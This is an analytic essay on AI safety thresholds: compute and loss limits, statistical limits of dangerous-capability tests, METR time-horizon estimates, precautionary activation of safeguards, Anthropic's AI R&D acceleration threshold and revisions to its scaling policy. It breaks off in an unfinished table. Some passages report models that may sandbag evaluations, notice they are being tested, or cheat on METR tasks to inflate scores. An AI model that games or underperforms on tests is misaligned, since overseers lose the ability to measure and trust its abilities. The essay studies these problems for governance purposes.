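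This objection is serious when perplexity is used to choose between two similar models, and weaker when it is used to track long trends. Pretraining pushes a model to match its confidence to its accuracy, at least on text like its training data, and Veličković and colleagues found that a change in the kind of data was a key cause of bad choices. Misplaced confidence is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.76. But a limit has to separate similar models, allowing one to train at 0.705 and forbidding another at 0.695, and a difference in confidence could easily explain a gap that small.

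Pachocki responds to the charge of detachment by arguing that people should care about perplexity because progress on it leads to entirely new abilities. That is a good reason to track perplexity, but a weaker reason to stop at any particular value.

Pachocki also raises a difficulty that would grow as models improve. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the unpredictable part accounts for a loss of 0.60. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 then removes 0.07 of the 0.16 that could be removed, or 44%. If the unpredictable part is only 0.30, the same reduction removes 15%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears this minimum, while each small improvement brings a larger increase in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits, such as 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70, would therefore allow larger and larger jumps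 in ability. The limits would need to get closer together, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the size of the unpredictable part.

### Comparing companies

A common limit needs scores that are comparable across companies, and one such comparison already exists. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the base version of its MAI-2 model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which he described as in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given permission, and Suleyman says the scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

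He added that this was a special case. Other developers use other tokenizers and do not have OpenAI's code, so he thinks the industry may have to report bits per byte and find other test sets. The underlying problem is that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity, as Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*.

Bits per byte measures error per byte of text rather than per token. Dividing a per-token score by the average number of bytes per token and by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits per byte. For example, company A's model might score 0.76 with tokens averaging 3.5 bytes, while company B's model scores 0.80 with tokens averaging 4.0 bytes.

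| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-perplexity per token** | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| **Average token length** | 3.5 bytes | 4.0 bytes |
| **Bits per byte** | 0.313 | 0.289 |

A has the lower score per token, but B's model predicts the text better. A common limit of 0.78 per token would therefore stop A and let B continue. B could gain this advantage without cheating, since companies choose longer tokens for ordinary reasons such as speed.

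Converting to bits per byte solves this problem, but the score still depends on the choice of text. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) reports that three small models generally had lower perplexity on mathematics than on other kinds of data, although mathematics was harder for them to learn. A company whose test set contained more mathematics could therefore report a better score without having a better model. Testing every model on the same text would help, but a model trained on a lot of similar code would still have an advantage on OpenAI's test. Sharing the text more widely also makes it easier for a developer to train on it, deliberately or by accident.

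Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is more optimistic. In a reply quoted by thezvi, she calls perplexity a natural measure to track, and to build limits around, in many possible schemes for pacing AI. She hopes other companies will publish their scores. thezvi agrees that they should, and does not mind if the scores are not comparable at first, because he cares most about how each company's scores change from one model to the next. Anthropic may have to wait to respond, because it recently sold shares to the public and, as thezvi points out, securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December.

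Scores that are comparable only within a company can show whether progress is speeding up, but they can't support a common limit. Each company could instead promise not to improve on its own best score by more than, say, 0.02, but that would keep the companies in their current order. A company at 0.85 would have to stop far behind one at 0.74, even though its models were less dangerous, so it would have little reason to sign.

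### Which number for which job

Compute is a better trigger than training loss. A developer knows it earliest, everyone can count it the same way once a rule defines N and includes reinforcement learning, and a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Drift also matters less, provided that somebody sets the threshold well below the level that causes concern and lowers it regularly.

Loss works well as a second trigger inside a single company. A developer could promise a full round of tests, including a search for abilities nobody has thought of, whenever a new base model's loss is at least 0.02 below the company's previous best. The developer wouldn't need to compare its models with rivals' or have a theory about what happens at a loss of 0.70. At OpenAI, this trigger would have gone off repeatedly in 2026, when pretraining sped up, but it would have missed much of the rise of reasoning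 models before then. The developer would therefore need a separate trigger for large advances in post-training.

Serving as a limit is harder, and neither compute nor training loss can do it alone for long. A compute cap is easy to state, but it allows more capable models every year, at a rate nobody can predict to within a factor of two. A loss limit has the advantage of accounting for better pretraining algorithms, but the capability it allows also rises over time, as OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 showed.

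Loss is the more promising unit for a short freeze among a few leading developers. Post-training methods have less time to improve over several months, so the relation between loss and capability would change less, and a handful of companies could agree to measure loss in bits per byte on one private test set. They could also limit both how low a base model's loss may go and how much compute may be used for reinforcement learning afterwards, which would close the largest gap in each measure. These limits would not restrict how much people spend on using the finished model, so developers would still have to test what their models can do when somebody pays for a thousand attempts.

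## What to do at a capability threshold when the evaluation is unfinished

Testing what a model can do takes much longer than reading a loss score, and the results are more open to dispute. A capability threshold starts as a written description, such as OpenAI's, which refers to giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Someone has to turn that description into tasks and a score before anyone can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Developers often have to decide what to do with the model before the scores are conclusive.

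### From a sentence to a score

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025 show how a developer can use a substitute task when it can't test for a danger directly. The company's policy described the danger as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. As the substitute, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some worked with only the internet, and others with help from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders then scored the plans.

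Anthropic also had to decide what score would be alarming. Using simplified models of an attack, it estimated that a fivefold improvement in the plans would add significant risk, and that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. According to Claude Opus 4's system card (the developer's published report on its tests), people with only the internet averaged 25% and people with the model averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

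The measured improvement was below 2.8 times, but each average had an error margin of 13 percentage points. If each was off by only half its margin, with true values of 18.5% and 69.5%, the improvement would be about 3.8 times. At the extremes of both margins, it could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. Anthropic decided that the model was too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

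An error margin doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of task. The trial may overstate the danger because writing a plan is easier than growing a pathogen, or understate it because a real attacker could work with the model for months.

Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. To reduce this risk, they remove its refusals, give it tools and let it make many attempts, and they leave a margin for what they still miss. Suppose, with made-up figures, that serious danger begins at a score of 60% and that users have tended to beat the testers' best scores by 10 points within a few months of release. The alarm threshold should then be 50% or lower, before any allowance for the time between tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy addressed part of this problem by requiring a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements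 in post-training and similar techniques.

A margin based on what users found later does not account for a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and might notice more often that they are being tested. Developers have no record of past cases to help them estimate how large a margin deliberate underperformance requires.

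### What twenty failures prove

Even a perfect choice of task leaves a statistical problem. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. It may be incapable of the task, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time would also fail 20 times in a row in about 36% of such trials. To find the highest success rate, p, that the result still allows at 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

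(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The testers can say only that the model probably succeeds less than about 14% of the time. That is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, because ten attempts at a 14% success rate give a 78% chance of at least one success. To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row.

This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tasks resemble what an attacker would do. Twenty attempts at one puzzle give much less information than one attempt at each of twenty different puzzles, since a model that lacks a trick the puzzle requires will fail every time. Good tasks are expensive to make, so test suites often contain few of the hardest ones, which matter most near a threshold.

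### A limit of 24 hours

METR's time horizons are an example of results that people try to compare with a threshold. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that it is so wide because the suite had only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI points out that the model's success on some of the hardest tasks made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability.

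Suppose that governments had agreed to forbid models with a time horizon above 24 hours. If the agreement relied on the best estimate, Anthropic could have continued, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was half the limit. If Anthropic had to show with 95% confidence that the model was below the limit, it would have had to stop, because the confidence interval extends to 66 hours. If a regulator had to show with the same confidence that the model was above the limit, it would have failed, because the interval starts at 5.3 hours. The outcome would therefore have depended on the agreement's rule for inconclusive results.

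OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been even harder to judge. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is well below a 24-hour limit, the middle one is almost three times the limit, and the highest is more than eleven times the limit.

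More trials would not settle this, because the dispute is about what counts as success. A model that gets its score by cheating has not shown that it can do the programming. But if the limit is meant to guard against models that evade human control, the ability to get round a test's rules may be the one to worry about. The parties would have to agree on how to score cheating before they tested a model, because afterwards each would know which scoring rule suited it.

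METR also could not have enforced such a limit with its existing tasks. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. To enforce a 24-hour limit, it would need many tasks shorter than 24 hours and many longer, and it would have to time people on each. As a made-up example, if three people each attempted 30 tasks of 48 hours, the work would take 4,320 hours, or a little over two years for one person. By the time the tasks were ready, they might be too easy for new models. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

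### Acting before the answer is clear

In several cases, companies could not rule out through testing that a model had crossed a threshold, so they applied that threshold's safeguards. This is called precautionary activation.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. Classifiers screened conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter controls on data leaving the company's systems made the weights harder to steal. Anthropic judged that the model did not need ASL-4, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

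OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "high" capability in biology and chemistry. It trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, monitored conversations continuously and prepared to suspend accounts that misused it.

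In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model it treated as "high" in cybersecurity. The system card describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI added monitoring and gave vetted security professionals a separate way to access the more sensitive abilities.

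On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was "critical" in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the "critical" designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

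The Astra case is the best evidence for acting early, since OpenAI's doubt proved justified within 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff could have spent those days using a "critical" model under weaker controls. In the other cases, nobody has shown that the safeguards were needed.

Activating safeguards unnecessarily is a fairly small burden when they already exist. In Anthropic's early 2025 paper on its classifiers, one version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computation. The company can accept that while it continues testing. If the safeguards had still needed two years of work, the burden would have been much greater, because Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until they were ready.

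However, these cases probably make companies look more cautious than they are. A company that treats an unclear result as a pass has no activation to announce, so outsiders mostly hear about the unclear results that companies treated with caution.

### A threshold for the speed of research

Besides its thresholds for weapons, which concern what a user might do with a model, Anthropic has a threshold for its models' effect on its own research. The danger is that models could speed up the development of their successors so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed over whether the company had crossed this threshold.

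Anthropic's October 2024 policy stated this threshold partly in terms of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Acceleration would count as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average growth had been about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

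The version in force since July 2026 concerns capabilities instead. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of improvement doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

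Doubling the pace of improvement is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and the policy distinguishes the two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that is accurate but applies to only 55% of the time a research project used to take, with the rest spent waiting for training runs and experiments, the project would take about half as long. Self-reports like these are also hard to interpret, so the twelvefold figure doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold.

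In the public version of its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It had less confidence in this than before because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

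METR was already investigating, and its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal test scores, data on training and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR also said that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

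The larger report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026. Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

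The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. The estimate includes unreleased models, and thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, from the system card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7. Someone who watched only public models would therefore have seen a weaker trend.

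80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. That easily satisfies the policy's condition that AI account for a substantial part of the speed-up. It is much less clear whether progress is twice as fast overall.

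The total depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in METR's comparison period and 19 points a year since. If Anthropic had earlier sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the policy's comparison would give a factor of only about 1.6. METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because Anthropic had an unusually slow start and because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low, since METR says it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

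The estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

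Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much".

### Crossing a threshold by forecast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable if a best estimate of about two is enough, but harder to defend if Anthropic must be confident that the true figure is at least two, because METR's interval extends well below that.

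Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave the company's first reply. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

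Five days later, the company announced its answer in a share-sale filing, which Zinner compares with the earlier drafts. At the start of November, the prospectus had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amendment on 10 November said that Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain.

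Both statements can be true, because the policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Including expected doublings has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores reflect the pace of research some months earlier. The company admitted in the same filings that it once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a rule based only on observed scores would tend to repeat that mistake.

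But a forecast is also easier to skew than a test result. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could predict slower progress, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. The forecast in this case is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, which may not be true of the next one.

Anthropic's requirements are less definite now than they were for Claude Opus 4. Its policy's plans for this threshold include recording all critical activity in AI development, using AI to search those records for threats, and doing ambitious research on security. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. At the end of November, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that he had moved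 dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 to follow. These steps fit the plans, though the threshold was not among his main reasons for the delay.

### Who has to prove what

In all these cases, the outcome depended less on the test than on who had the burden of proof. A policy can require the developer to show that its model is below the threshold, as Anthropic in effect did with Claude Opus 4. Or it can leave the developer unrestricted until someone shows that the model is above it, as Amazon's policy appears to do by requiring that evaluations "demonstrate" a crossing.

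The two rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose a limit forbids any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10% of the time, and whoever has the burden of proof must meet it with 95% confidence. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong answer for a model well above or well below the limit.

| | With 29 attempts | With 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer must prove the model is below 10%:** chance of stopping a model whose true rate is 2% | 44% | 5% |
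| **A regulator must prove the model is above 10%:** chance of allowing a model whose true rate is 20% | 64% | 13% |

With only 20 attempts, no model could pass under the stricter rule, because even a model that failed all 20 could have a true success rate as high as 14%. More testing makes both kinds of mistake rarer, but only the stricter rule gives developers a reason to do it. A developer that must prove its model is below the limit will pay for 100 attempts if a harmless model would probably not pass with 29. If the developer can instead proceed until somebody proves the model is above the limit, it gains nothing from better tests, which might supply that proof.

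This is a strong reason to put the burden on developers, who also know more about their models than anyone else. But tests with human participants and laboratories are slow, so a developer could have to hold back a harmless model for months to complete them, and small companies would find this hardest. A developer might also meet the burden with easier tests, so somebody else should choose or at least approve the tasks.

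Different responses can require different amounts of evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose extra safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million in harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A halt that costs $20 million and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only above 20%. An inconclusive test can therefore justify turning on a classifier but not stopping a project. A company that adopts this reasoning needs to have its safeguards ready, or its only protective option will be to halt.

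If Anthropic had been required to show that its acceleration factor was below two, the threshold would have counted as crossed by August at the latest, because the company's own private report called a factor above two plausible. Anthropic declared the crossing on 10 November, nearly four months after the July date at which METR thought it plausible. If the pace of progress had doubled by July, those four months produced about as much improvement as eight months used to. An earlier declaration might have been wrong, but it might also have started the extra security work sooner, and work on security and monitoring is useful even if the factor was only 1.6.

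A developer can also reach the right conclusion about a model on inadequate evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Models had saturated most of the relevant tests by then, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

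That last piece of evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Developers could not get such evidence under a strict burden of proof before release. A release to a small group, which OpenAI chose for Astra's full cyber abilities, could supply some of it at lower risk. A small release does not help in the same way with the acceleration threshold, because the relevant users are the developer's own researchers, and the danger comes from their work with the model.

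## Whether developers have kept thresholds they set in advance

Outsiders have rarely caught a leading developer ignoring one of its own thresholds. More often, a developer has rewritten a threshold, or the safeguards attached to it, as its models came close. Company policies allow such changes, but they defeat the purpose of fixing thresholds early, which was to hold developers to their promises even when keeping them became difficult.

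Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for most of the changes.

### The promise to define the next level

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered its models at the time, and level 3 covered the next step up in danger. Anthropic put off defining level 4 because nobody had built such systems, and it compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each level by the time it reached the one before, so the deadline depended on capability rather than a date.

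On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in time. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifty-two days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. The original promise would have required it to define the next level's evaluations by then.

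Anthropic had done part of what it promised. It had written thresholds for more dangerous capabilities in biology and AI research, and it tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release, but it had not worked out the safeguards that would go with them. Nine months later, in its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

### The lapses of the first year

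Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts.
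- In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the promised buffer, under which an alarm should sound while a model is still a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the three days but less so for the buffer. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated, a developer uses up a sixfold buffer in about six months.

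The revised policy relaxed both numerical requirements that Anthropic had missed. It extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could calculate the buffer with any confidence. Still, a company that drops a target after missing it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the target was flawed.

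Other changes in the same revision better support the case for provisional thresholds, and are the kind that advocates of early release hope for. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic had set this threshold partly to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It reduced the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the capability, at the level it first chose, did not justify those safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, a danger that Painter remembers the early policies missing.

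### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

The change that drew the most suspicion was made in a footnote. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's level 3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. That day, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the level 3 standard into effect.

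Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This analysis is reasonable, but Anthropic could have published it months earlier, because it knew the threshold was near. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that when Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had already acknowledged that its next models might need the stronger safeguards.

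In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, describes confusion inside the company about what the standard required. Some people believed it required stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its new limits on data leaving its systems. If the first group was right, the company would have needed to either delay the release or change the text.

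### The end of the pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise to stop training or deploying models if necessary. In 2023, it wrote that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would not deploy that system or train more powerful ones until it had safeguards in place. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

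Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that protection against theft by state-level attackers moved from the plans to the recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 safeguards. But it dropped a requirement to produce a written case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had controlled the risks from misaligned models.

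Anthropic was close to having to produce that document. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which include some of what the document would cover. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders also saw a reasonable probability of crossing the more distant thresholds within two years.

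The first reason Anthropic gave for the change was what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers, but the evidence was inconclusive. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

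The higher levels also required more than a single company could deliver. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which described the strictest of its five security levels for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

### Karnofsky's defence

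Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but he gives the most detailed public account of how a threshold affects the people who have to apply it.

His most important claim is that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, at great commercial cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

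This complicates the argument that fixing a threshold early guards against bias. Anthropic could not easily move the threshold during an evaluation, but it still decided whether a model had reached the threshold, and a harsher consequence gave the company a stronger reason to decide that the model had not. An early threshold works better against bias if someone other than the developer measures the model.

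Karnofsky also denies that a voluntary pause was ever one of his main goals. He wanted policies that made companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thinks embarrassment is enough for that. In his experience, a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as robustness to jailbreaks turned out to be. Protecting the weights against states within two years proved too ambitious. Companies could only work on long shots or small improvements, and the urgency disappeared.

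He considered and rejected waiting until Anthropic could no longer keep the pledge. He argues that a last-minute change would have looked worse, and that the old requirements were harming planning every day. He also thinks that openly invoking an escape clause would have alarmed no one, because Anthropic couldn't have shown that the danger was real.

That last argument is hard to dismiss, but it also applies to the replacement policy. A developer that can't persuade the public that a threshold matters, even when about to cross it, will also find it hard to persuade the public that the new policy is good enough.

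### What the critics had relied on

In the newsletter Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, editor Shakeel Hashim accepts much of Anthropic's logic but objects that the company says it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it means that it will not. He thinks the episode proves that voluntary commitments do not work, even at the company that seemed most committed to them. Jared Kaplan told him that Anthropic had hoped its early commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, and that it would lose its credibility on AI risk if it stopped while others went ahead.

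Other critics focus on how Anthropic had described the old policy. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another writes that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the change the end of an experiment in self-government, but notes that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make it.

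Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old pledge would have attracted far more scrutiny. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time, which cover some internal models as well as public ones.

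Their view is persuasive as a judgement on the new policy, but it does not make the old policy evidence that early promises bind developers. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and breaking it, and after seeing more clearly what keeping it would involve. The economic theory of time-inconsistent plans would predict much the same.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's pledge had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to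 act.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI soon made similar exceptions. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

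OpenAI attached conditions to the exception. It must first confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement requirement is the most useful because outsiders can check it, while the other conditions depend on OpenAI's assessment of its competitor and itself.

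OpenAI was near a threshold when it added the clause. In February 2025 it had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology. It applied the safeguards for that level and did not use the clause to avoid them.

A promise that depends on rivals can still be strong. In the two-developer example, only a conditional promise led both developers to hold. Its strength depends on what it requires when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence is unclear, the strong safeguards would therefore have stayed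 in place under the old policy but are not required under the new one.

Under the present wording, if Anthropic has no clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. Even then, it promises to delay only to match those competitors' protection. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so is about 41%. One careless or secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the promise, although the company could still pause for other reasons and says it would strongly consider doing so.

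### The changes side by side

| Change | How near the threshold was | Direction | Stated reason |
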